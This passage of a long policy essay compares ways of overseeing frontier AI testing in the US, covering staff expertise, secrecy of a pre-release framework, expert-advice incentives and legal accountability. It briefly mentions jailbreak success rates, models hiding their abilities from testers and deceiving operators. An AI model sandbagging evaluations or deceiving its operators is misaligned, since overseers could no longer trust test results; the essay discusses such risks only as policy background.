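The skill is worth 9*b* if *s* is 0.9 but only *b* if *s* is 0.5. An official who must give up 3*b* to learn the skill gains from training in the first post but not in the second, and would break even at a survival chance of 0.75. A modest rise in political risk can thus end the training altogether, even if the government never closes the office.

Influence affects *b*. If officials ignore an engineer's tests or stop her from publishing them, the benefit of getting better at testing falls, even if her job is completely secure. CAISI's staff have had trouble on both counts. Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) offers some support for this. It used a survey of senior federal officials and found that politicisation was associated with more career officials planning to leave and less investment in expertise.

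The model fits AI imperfectly because much of the skill is also useful outside government. An engineer who learns to break an AI system's safeguards can take that skill to Anthropic or OpenAI, so she may learn it even if she expects CAISI to close next year. The government then has to persuade her to stay. The model works better for knowledge that only the government uses, such as how an AI system's hacking ability compares with what foreign spies can already do.

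The prediction about zealots should also worry supporters of an agency a little. People who take a large pay cut to test AI models often believe that AI is dangerous, and a president who disagrees may see them as opponents. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing the testers' methods, so that outsiders can judge whether the testers' opinions have affected the results, and by recruiting people who disagree with one another.

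None of this requires the office to be open. A career post at the NSA may well have a higher *s* than any post at CAISI. A 120-day task force gives its own staff almost no reason to learn a difficult skill, but most of its members and advisers have permanent employers to go back to.

### Programmes under appointees and under career managers

David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) is the best-known test of whether career officials perform better than political appointees. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with hiring on merit in the federal government.

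Lewis found that federal programmes in bureaus headed by political appointees scored about five points lower than those in bureaus headed by career managers, after he allowed for other differences. He compared about 600 programmes using grades from George W. Bush's budget office, whose examiners scored each programme from 0 to 100 on purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. Since the president's own budget office awarded the grades, favouritism would more likely have helped the appointees than hurt them.

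Lewis also examined why programmes under career managers scored higher. The career managers had more experience in their bureaus and had stayed longer in their jobs, and both were associated with higher scores. The appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was linked to better results. In a later study with Nick Gallo, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), Lewis found that programmes did worse under appointees from the campaign or the party than under other appointees. Presidents can therefore limit the harm to performance by choosing appointees more carefully.

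A career expert who dislikes the government of the day may do worse work, and protection from dismissal won't fix that. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched federal personnel records to voter registrations and followed the same procurement officers through changes of president. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on that officer's contracts were about 8% higher than the average overrun. The researchers suspected that low morale was the cause.

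Guillermo Toral's *How Patronage Delivers* (2024) disagrees with Lewis more strongly. It found that political appointees in Brazilian local government could sometimes provide better public services because their connections got them resources and made them easier for politicians to supervise. Supporters of a White House committee make a similar claim about access to the president. An older study of American state revenue forecasts, by George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas, found that forecasts were most accurate where governments mixed the two kinds of official, for example by putting an appointee in charge of staff hired on merit.

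Lewis's result carries over to AI only loosely. The budget office was grading established programmes with known goals, such as grants and park management, while there is no agreed way to grade a test for loss of control. Long experience in a bureau also matters less when the whole field of government testing is three years old. Most of UK AISI's technical leaders came from companies and universities and were neither party loyalists nor career civil servants, so they don't fit his categories. Lewis also compared managers, so his results are very weak evidence about who should decide on a model's release. I expect the direction of his finding to hold for a testing office, but not the size.

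### Borrowed experts and the NSA

Supporters of a committee reasonably point out that the government already employs experts, and that a committee can use them without building a new agency. For some dangers, a committee has little choice but to rely on them. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests, the classifier was right 96% of the time. Few people outside the weapons laboratories know enough about which facts are secret to have written the test questions.

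The NSA has a similar advantage in hacking. Its staff spend their careers finding and exploiting software flaws, and it has long been known as one of the country's largest employers of mathematicians. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center, which has published guidance with allied governments on protecting AI systems from attack. These skills are close to those that the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are meant to measure.

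Outsiders have little evidence of how well the NSA tests frontier models because its budget and benchmarks are classified. The NSA has not said how many of its people do this work. Press reports in 2025 described a plan to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs, but not how many of those jobs involved AI. Securing an AI system against spies also requires different knowledge from measuring what a criminal could do with it. It seems safe to assume that the NSA can judge a model's hacking skills well, but there is much less reason to assume that it can judge a model's abilities in biology or recognize signs that a model is deceiving its operators.

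An expert agency can borrow people just as a committee can. In November 2024 CAISI, under its old name, began leading a group that brought in testers from the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy and Homeland Security. In Britain a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in 2025. IFP lists several ways for CAISI to borrow more people, such as taking on staff whom another agency still pays, but calls them piecemeal measures that would not be enough even for a small version of the centre.

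The Fable episode exposed a weakness in borrowing experts. The NSA's reported finding covered only whether someone could remove the guardrails, and no published evidence shows that anyone at the White House meeting asked whether removing them gave attackers anything new. A committee needs at least a few technical people of its own, if only to know what to ask the experts it borrows and to notice when they have answered a different question.

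The committee also needs someone to train its experts. The NSA will keep training hackers whatever the task force does, because it needs them for its own work. No other agency has the same reason to train people who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from a tester, so the committee would probably have to turn to CAISI for them.

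## What must be kept secret, and what secrecy costs

Outsiders can partly judge UK AISI's testers from their published work. They can no longer do that for CAISI, and they never could for the NSA's tests of AI models. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a report explaining how to make a model break into a power grid would also show attackers how to do it. But officials can cite security to withhold almost anything, including a list of members or an embarrassing result. A fair test of whether an item should be secret is what an attacker could do with it.

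| What officials may withhold | What an attacker could do with it | Security case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous details, such as working exploits and jailbreak prompts | Use them at once | Very strong, at least until someone fixes the flaw |
| Rules, such as definitions, criteria and deadlines | Very little, unless they include the exact test questions | Weak for the rules, strong for the questions |
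| Membership: who decides, who tests, which companies get early access | Choose people and companies to spy on | Weak for senior officials, moderate for testers and companies |
| Deliberations: who argued for what | Learn about disagreements, and sometimes about intelligence | Usually weak; the better argument is that people speak more freely in private |
| Results: how dangerous a model is | Learn which model is worth stealing or downloading | Moderate before release or repair, weak afterwards |
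| Reasons for a decision | Occasionally, identify an intelligence source | Weak, except where such a source is involved |

Test questions need to stay secret because a developer who had them could train a model to fail them on purpose, which would hide what the model can do. Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus but keeping the exam questions secret.

Deciding whether to publish test results is harder. If customers can reach a model only through its maker, publishing a bad result gives the maker a reason to repair it. Nobody can repair every copy of an open model, and if a published result shows that one is unusually good at hacking, criminals will know which to download. But they would probably learn this from each other within days, and defenders need the warning too, so the danger justifies at most a short delay in publishing.

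### The order to CAISI to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's article, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

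The administration has never properly explained the pause. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the pause was to last while officials carried out Executive Order 14409, and it came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which numerous agencies contributed. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work CAISI already did, so a dispute over who should do that work may have contributed to the pause.

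The worry about misuse is a good reason to edit reports but a weak reason to stop publishing them all. CAISI had mostly published scores and success rates, which are of little use to an attacker. On 1 May, less than six weeks before the Journal's article, it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone could already download and test. The pause covered reports on models like this one and on American models that CAISI examines before release. The security case is stronger for the American models, because their makers may still be repairing the safeguards when CAISI examines them.

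In a letter to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, Sen. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical, but asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". His main argument was that the leading laboratories rely on outside researchers to look for weaknesses in their models, and those researchers build on what CAISI publishes. If he is right, the pause also makes private testing somewhat worse, which officials might not notice because that testing happens outside the government.

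Members of Congress asked about the halt again in August, and in November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The July note on Kimi K3 is apparently a small exception. Another is DualChem, a set of tests for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. The data company Scale AI published it on 28 October through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark is useful for measuring models, but the public still lacks the government's findings about particular ones.

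### The testing framework

Executive Order 14409 classified the benchmarks for hacking skill but not the voluntary framework for early access to models, and many people expected to read the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official added that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

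Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to the White House the next day to review the document. The White House did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios found a month later that the companies were essentially working from memory.

The public knows about the framework only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that it defines neither term. One source said the definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. Officials from several offices take part in the review, which lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the company's own employees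 have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The final version had no process for publicly reporting accidents that models cause before their release, although OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

If these accounts are accurate, secrecy is protecting very little. A precise threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it, but an undefined term can't be used that way. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out an attack, but sees no justification for hiding definitions and criteria. He also argues that a hidden evaluation fails at its basic purpose, which is to make the public trust the models. That goes too far. The order is mainly about protecting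 computer networks, and a secret test can still help officials repair them in time, though it can't reassure anyone who doesn't already trust the people running it.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI companies with banks. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes him as saying that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation, and that savers need to know their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing rules, but it supports publishing results less strongly, because American regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors into a run. A bad rating for an AI model might send customers to a rival, but they would not lose their savings.

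Secrecy may also cost American companies business. In a 2026 letter, U.S. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, all Democrats, argued that customers and allies will avoid building on American models if officials can restrict access to them under rules nobody else can read. The senators noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the Fable order. This is weak evidence, since many things move a share price, but their argument is reasonable. They asked for an unclassified account, within 30 days, of the standards, the responsible officials and the companies' right of reply, "with a classified annex if necessary".

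The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The request also covered the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first release, two weeks after the lawsuit, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in it beyond the names of two officials.

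On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government withheld:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
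- a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority;
- 28 messages telling laboratories which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model.

The government withheld the messages partly on grounds of commercial confidentiality, because officials had drawn the partners from the companies' private customer lists. It withheld the framework partly on grounds of national security, and said in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The national security exemption applies only to classified information, but the official who spoke in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then, or the August official may have spoken imprecisely.

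### Whether secrecy favours the largest companies

The broadest protest came from 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories told Trump on 9 September that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" could entrench those companies' models and help the companies capture their regulator. The signatories accepted withholding some portions for security or confidentiality.

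They argue that a company that knows the rules can design its tests and safeguards around them while it is still training a model, and that one that doesn't may have to redo the work. They also argue that companies consulted on the rules can shape them. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the framework was finished. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the conversations. Customers may then treat the government's review as a seal of approval that only insiders can get. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that companies without a briefing could have trouble deciding whether to take part.

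The administration has replied only in general terms, without answering the point about competition. A White House official said in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than those three, and in September an official said that it was still working with industry on how to apply the framework.

A better reply is that the framework is voluntary and covers only the most advanced closed models, so most small companies have nothing to submit, and some may gain from having fewer obstacles. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that view alongside the fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The harm is probably greatest for a closed-model company just below the frontier, which will need the rules soon but cannot plan for them unless the seven pages are published.

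### Why experts may speak more freely in private

A more respectable argument for some secrecy is that people who know the public is watching may give the advice that makes them look good.

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat models an expert who receives private evidence about which of two actions is right. Able experts receive better evidence than poor ones, but the principal (the person or body the expert works for) can't tell which kind it has. The expert wants to look able. The principal might see the expert's action, its consequences, or both.

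Prat found that the principal gains from seeing the consequences, because good choices then reveal able experts. Seeing the action can do harm, particularly if the consequences are hidden. Suppose that, before any evidence comes in, everyone expects an able expert to choose A. An expert whose evidence points to B then has a reason to ignore it and choose A. The principal gets a worse choice and learns less about the expert, because able and poor experts now behave alike. This problem depends on one action being more typical of able experts than the other, and good information about consequences reduces the temptation to ignore the evidence.

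The consequences of AI oversight decisions are often hidden. If officials delay a model because of a warning, nobody finds out what it would have done. Overseers can partly address this by testing their testers, for example with models in which a colleague has planted faults. Incident reports also help, so it matters that the framework does not address public reporting.

*On Committees of Experts* (Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members share their evidence in private, then decide whether to start a project that looked unattractive beforehand. Outsiders see only the decision. Able members tend to reach the same correct conclusion, so open disagreement suggests that somebody is less able, and the members have a reason to present a united front. They also have a reason to favour starting the project. A sensible committee would start it only if its members agreed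 on strong evidence, so doing so makes them all look competent.

If AI systems are normally released, Visser and Swank's model implies that a closed committee will delay slightly too many of them and exaggerate how far its members agree. Prat's model implies that an expert who must give a public verdict will too often say what people expect, which for most systems is "safe". Neither model covers officials who want to help a friend or hide a blunder, and publicity is most useful against such officials.

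Conformity is mainly a problem for judgements. When CAISI reported that a jailbreak worked on 94% of malicious requests, it got the figure from a test, and a tester could have conformed only by falsifying it. The argument for privacy is therefore much stronger for advice about whether to release a model than for the measurements behind that advice.

### A worked example

A related problem can arise even when everyone eventually learns who was right. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that an expert's private evidence is right 70% of the time. If the evidence points to danger, the chance that the model really is dangerous rises from 20% to

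(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%.

The model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, so an expert whom the public judges by whether they are right will say "safe" and have a 63% chance of being correct.

Suppose a missed danger does five times as much harm as a false alarm. If *p* is the chance of danger, the expected harm is 5*p* from releasing the model and 1 − *p* from delaying it. Delay is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in six, or about 17%. At 37%, officials should clearly delay. If the evidence is reassuring, the chance of danger falls to about 10% and they should release the model.

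Over 100 models, the results would be:

| Policy | Dangers missed | False alarms | Correct verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert reports the evidence, and officials follow it | 6 | 24 | 70 | 54 |
| The expert always says "safe", and officials believe it | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Officials ignore the expert and delay every model | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The useless expert has the better record, with 80 correct verdicts against 70. Officials who realized the expert was useless would stop listening and delay everything, because their starting estimate of 20% is already above the one-in-six threshold for delay. That is better than believing the expert but much worse than getting honest advice.

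Secrecy is one way to protect the honest expert, but better scoring would also work. The public could ask for a probability instead of a verdict and score it by its squared difference from the truth, counting danger as 1 and safety as 0. An expert who says 37% or 10%, depending on the evidence, would average about 0.14, and one who always says 20% would average 0.16. Lower scores are better, so this method would favor the honest expert. But officials could not score predictions about models they had delayed unless they later found out what those models would have done.

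### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on these effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members seem to have believed that nobody kept a full record. In the autumn of 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan acknowledged that transcripts existed going back to 1976. The committee then agreed to publish them, each with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

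For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read the transcripts and recorded whether each participant voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal for interest rates. Participants became less likely to do so after 1993. Formal votes would have been a poor guide, because members often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. In an earlier study of the same committee, Meade found voiced disagreement about 30% of the time but formal dissents in only about 7.5% of votes.

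Other things changed at about the same time, which weakens this before-and-after comparison. For example, Greenspan's reputation was growing, so members might have deferred to him more anyway.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat tried to deal with this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose. Anything that affected both groups equally would not change the difference between them. They used software that groups words into topics by which ones tend to appear together, and measured what each member talked about and how.

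Hansen, McMahon and Prat found both good and bad effects. Once newer members knew that the discussions would be published, they came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, with more figures and a wider range of topics. In the discussion of policy, they joined in less of the back-and-forth and kept closer to Greenspan's subjects. The topics they raised also spread further into what others said later, which suggests that better preparation outweighed the loss of frankness. But this only measures influence on the conversation, and nobody knows whether publication led to better decisions on interest rates.

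Five years would be a long wait in AI, where a model can be obsolete within a year. A shorter delay would make the record more useful and probably make members more careful about what they said. It seems sensible for a release committee to publish its decisions and reasons quickly and withhold the transcript for some years.

The evidence from the Federal Reserve concerns deliberations. It doesn't support either American decision of 2026, because the administration withheld CAISI's results and the rules for testing.

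### A board that published on secret programmes

An oversight body can also see secret material and report on it to the public. In 2007, Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent agency to review the US government's counterterrorism programmes. Its five members have security clearances, and no more than three can come from the same party.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the classified files, questioned officials and published a report in January 2014. A majority concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis, and the board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Two members disagreed on the law, and the board published their statements.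 Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

In July 2014 the board published a report on a second programme, under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The board found this programme valuable and largely lawful, and the government declassified more than 100 facts so that the board could explain how the programme worked.

A similar body could read the NSA's benchmarks for AI and report whether they measure the right things, without publishing the questions. It could also check whether officials had a good reason to withhold a result. But Snowden had already exposed the telephone programme when the board reported on it, so it's less clear that the board would have told the public about a scandal nobody had leaked.

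In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member. The board needs three to open an investigation or issue an official report. Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge ruled in their favour in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. The classified programmes continued in the meantime without the board's full oversight.

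### Tiered disclosure for one cyber evaluation

Most findings about an AI model include some facts that should be public and others that almost nobody should know. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes three tiers: unclassified ratings, findings that only the laboratory sees, and classified details of what the model can do. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so between them they have worked in both a secretive agency and an open one.

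Suppose a company called Northlake submits a model called Heron for testing. Heron breaks into 18 of 50 practice networks, compared with 6 for its predecessor. A jailbreak gets past its safeguards in 4 of 10 attempts. During testing, Heron also finds an undisclosed flaw in real software that many water utilities use. An intelligence agency knows that a foreign service is already exploiting the flaw. Officials ask Northlake to delay the release by 14 days.

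| Finding | The public | Northlake | Cleared officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | A rating of "high", the definition of "high", and the score of 18 out of 50 | Where Heron succeeded and how, without the reusable test material | The full test and results |
| Jailbreak | Its success rate and whether the repair worked, once Northlake has made one | The exact prompts, at once | The exact prompts |
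| Flaw in the utilities' software | A notice when the patch is ready | That Heron found a serious flaw, with instructions to protect its records of the test | Full details, which they also pass to the software's maker |
| Foreign use of the flaw | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | The intelligence and its source |
| Request for delay | Who made it, why, and when it ends | The same, with the technical evidence | The full reasons |

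A spy could learn from a published score that Heron is worth stealing, but could probably guess that from Northlake's own advertising. The flaw is harder to handle because the utilities need protection before the patch is ready. Officials might advise them to disconnect certain equipment without saying why. Some engineers would work out the reason, but that risk is worth taking if the alternative is to leave the utilities exposed to an intelligence service that already knows about the flaw.

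Someone has to decide which facts belong in which tier. Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers in place from the first day because "national-security designations expand when left undefined". The framework may be an example. An official spoke of it as unclassified in August, but the government withheld it in October, partly on national security grounds. Having each secret expire on a set date unless someone renews it would slow the expansion, as would giving the decision to someone other than the officials a finding might embarrass.

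Officials must also be honest about what they leave out of the public column. If they extended Heron's delay because of the foreign service, a notice that cited only the jailbreak would mislead Northlake's customers and might lead other companies to fix the wrong problem. Officials could state in the notice that a classified reason contributed to the decision and name the body that had checked it.

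## To whom each arrangement answers

The officials who delayed Heron in that example would be using power over Northlake and its customers, who could fairly ask what entitles the officials to that power. One answer is that voters chose the president, the president chose the officials, and voters can punish the president for what the officials do. Another is that the officials followed a fair procedure: they gave reasons, let the company contest them, and had no stake in the result. Supporters of a committee mostly rely on the first answer, and supporters of an expert agency on the second. But each answer can also support the other arrangement, because a committee could follow a fair procedure and presidents appoint the heads of most agencies.

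### Authority from election and from procedure

Elections give voters some influence over the general direction of AI policy, since a voter who thinks the government too cautious or too careless can look for a candidate who agrees. But elections are a poor check on any one decision, because a voter who disliked the withdrawal of Fable but liked Trump's tax cuts has only one vote to cover both. Trump also cannot run again in 2028, so voters could punish only his party.

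Most people do not follow these decisions closely either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 American adults taken on 18 and 19 June, within a week of Fable going offline. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Officials can make this worse. After they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the White House denied having any say over releases, so a voter annoyed by the delay could not tell whom to blame.

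Procedural requirements work better for single decisions. If Lutnick had been required to publish his reasons and hear a reply before extending the order on Fable, Anthropic could have answered on the record.

But no procedure can determine how much risk the public should bear. In the earlier example of the expert who is tempted to say "safe", delay was right at a 37% chance of danger only because a missed danger did five times as much harm as a false alarm. If a missed danger does *k* times as much harm, officials should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is only 1.5, that threshold is 40%, and officials should release the same model on the same evidence. Testing the model does not reveal *k*, because *k* depends on how people weigh a cyberattack against, say, a few months' delay to medical research, and an engineer's opinion about that deserves no more weight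 than a nurse's.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, openly set a goal for acceptable risk in 1986. It decided that a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that goal, but they could not have derived the 0.1% from physics.

### What American law requires

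The law treats the two arrangements differently partly because of a dispute about the census. In 1990 the Commerce Department counted 922,819 military personnel serving abroad towards the population of their home states, which moved a seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. A lower court found the allocation arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), holding that the Commerce Secretary's figures had no legal effect until the president sent them to Congress, and that the president is not an "agency" under the act.

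Kovacs explains in *Constraining the Statutory President* that an agency making a binding decision must give notice, consider public comments and explain itself, and that a court can strike the decision down as arbitrary. The president has none of these duties, even when he uses a power that Congress gave him. Rosenblum (2023) observes in *Making Sense of Absence* that the Administrative Procedure Act contains "strikingly little" about the president. The Cato Institute (2022) points out that the president and the Commerce Department have overlapping powers over tariffs, yet courts review their decisions in drastically different ways.

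| Legal duty | An agency in the Commerce Department | A White House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act: notice, comment and reasons | Covers binding rules, but generally not voluntary standards or export controls | Does not cover the president, or a committee that only advises him |
| Freedom of Information Act: copies of records on request | Applies, with exemptions such as classified facts and trade secrets | Applies only if the committee has substantial authority of its own |
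| Federal Advisory Committee Act: open meetings and balanced membership | Covers groups of outside advisers, but not the agency's own staff | Exempts a committee made up entirely of federal officials |
| Review in court | Available once a decision has legal effect | Usually available only when a department acts on the committee's advice |
| Testimony to Congress | Routine | Routine for members with departments to run; White House aides often refuse |

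A company can often get around the president's exemption by waiting until an agency acts on the president's order, then suing over what the agency did. *Reviewing Presidential Orders* describes how opponents of Ronald Reagan's order on cost-benefit analysis did this. When Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the steel mills in 1952, the steel companies sued the secretary and won. If the Super Intelligence Force persuaded a department to issue an order, an AI company could sue the department. But OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court when officials merely asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

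An open agency could also escape court review if it only published findings. In 2002 a federal appeals court threw out the tobacco industry's challenge to an Environmental Protection Agency report that classed second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. The court reasoned that the report had no direct legal effect. A company that thought CAISI had published a false result would probably meet the same obstacle, so Congress would have to include a right of reply in the statute.

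Courts are still working out how to apply the rule from *Meyer v. Bush* that probably keeps the task force's files closed. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, described the test as whether a White House unit "exercises substantial independent authority" or exists only to advise and assist the president. The watchdog group CREW had requested records from the U.S. DOGE Service, Trump's cost-cutting unit, and the court refused to block an order that let CREW question officials about what the unit did. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in its *Order List* (2025). The justices wanted narrower questions and said a unit's status cannot depend on its "ability to persuade", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*.

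In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Department of Justice, 2026), the administration told the Supreme Court that the questioning was too intrusive for a body that advises the president. CREW (2026) answered that the act expressly covers the Executive Office of the President and that courts, not Congress, had created the exception for advisers.

The Super Intelligence Force has so far worked mainly by persuading companies and departments, which would not require it to open its files. If Trump gave it the power to delay an AI release, the case for treating it as an agency would become much stronger, so he would have to accept some loss of secrecy.

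Agency documents can also become secret when officials send them to the White House. Judge Garcia (2025) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that strategic plans agencies had submitted under a Biden order on voting access were privileged and therefore exempt from disclosure. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, CAISI could send its assessments straight to the National Security Council, and officials might claim the same privilege for them. This is another reason for Congress to require public summaries.

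The exemption for all-official committees can apply even when outsiders take part in meetings. In a 2005 case over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, whose critics said energy executives had taken part in its work, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. AI executives could therefore regularly attend the Super Intelligence Force's meetings without giving the public a right to be there. Trump could have chosen a committee with outside members instead. Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, rate such committees highly for transparency and ease of creation, but warn that they can only advise and may not last long.

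Congress can question people from both arrangements. Jeffrey Kessler testified about the Fable decision because he runs a bureau that Congress oversees. Susie Wiles, to whom the task force reports, could refuse to testify by citing the long-standing claim of presidents' lawyers that Congress cannot compel a president's closest aides. Federal judges have rejected that claim, but the lawsuits can outlast the Congress that issued the subpoena. The task force's four leaders all hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so committees can call them about their own departments. The committees would probably learn much less about what the four had advised Trump to do.

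### A named person who can say no

Most of these duties produce explanations after a decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, argue that control over AI needs a particular person who can stop a system and who answers for failing to. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A warning changes nothing unless somebody with authority acts on it.
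2. If a group shares the authority, each member can leave the refusal to someone else.
3. One identifiable person should therefore own each important decision.
4. That person needs enough information, independence and time to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or reverse it before the harm becomes permanent.
5. The person must also have something to lose by not acting.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires the possibility of consequences. An official who testifies for six hours but never has to change anything is only answerable. They also distrust powers that exist only on paper. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore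 want every overseer to publish a name, a date, a number that others can measure (such as how many decisions changed after a challenge) and proof that someone has used or tested its power to order a stop.

Their evidence is thin. They collected fifty older mechanisms for checking power, from football referees to product recalls. These show that societies often give someone the authority to refuse, but not that one person refuses better than a group. One of the fifty, the jury, is a committee that deliberates in secret. They concede that theory does not prove their measures would work. Three of them also develop tools for reviewing decisions, which their proposals would help to sell.

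Still, their test is worth applying to Washington. CAISI may detect a problem, but it has no power to stop a model, so it would be unfair to blame its director for a dangerous release.

The Super Intelligence Force has more influence, but no one is clearly responsible for its decisions. The day after the announcement, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. If a laboratory reported an alarming test result and nobody acted, the blame could fall on Jay Clayton as chairman, Emil Michael as builder of the reporting system, Wiles, or Trump. Executive Order 14409 has a similar weakness. The White House split the design of the testing scheme among several officials. It gave only one decision to a single person, the NSA director, who labels covered models but cannot stop anything by doing so.

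In June, Lutnick came closer to passing the test than either body has, because he signed both the order that stopped Fable and the one that released it. But he reportedly acted on Trump's instructions, and no law would have held him accountable if he had ignored the warning and criminals had then used Fable.

The argument is much stronger against a committee that decides collectively than against political control. The named person could be a cabinet secretary with a statutory duty or the director of an expert agency. A committee can still gather the evidence and leave the decision to one official, as CFIUS does when it refers its hardest cases to the president.

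Naming one person gives that official a reason to refuse too often, because everyone would see the harm from a model the official let through, while few would notice the benefits lost by delaying a safe one. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away very sick patients. The researchers would have reviewers judge whether the official weighed the evidence and answered objections in writing, whatever the outcome. That would probably reduce the bias without removing it, since the public will still judge by the outcome. A president can also dismiss a single official more easily than a whole board.

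### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission despite its expertise and legal mandate. Congress had created it in 1946 to run the nuclear weapons programme, and in 1954 told it both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate that industry's safety. The commission had the country's best nuclear scientists, many of them at national laboratories it funded.

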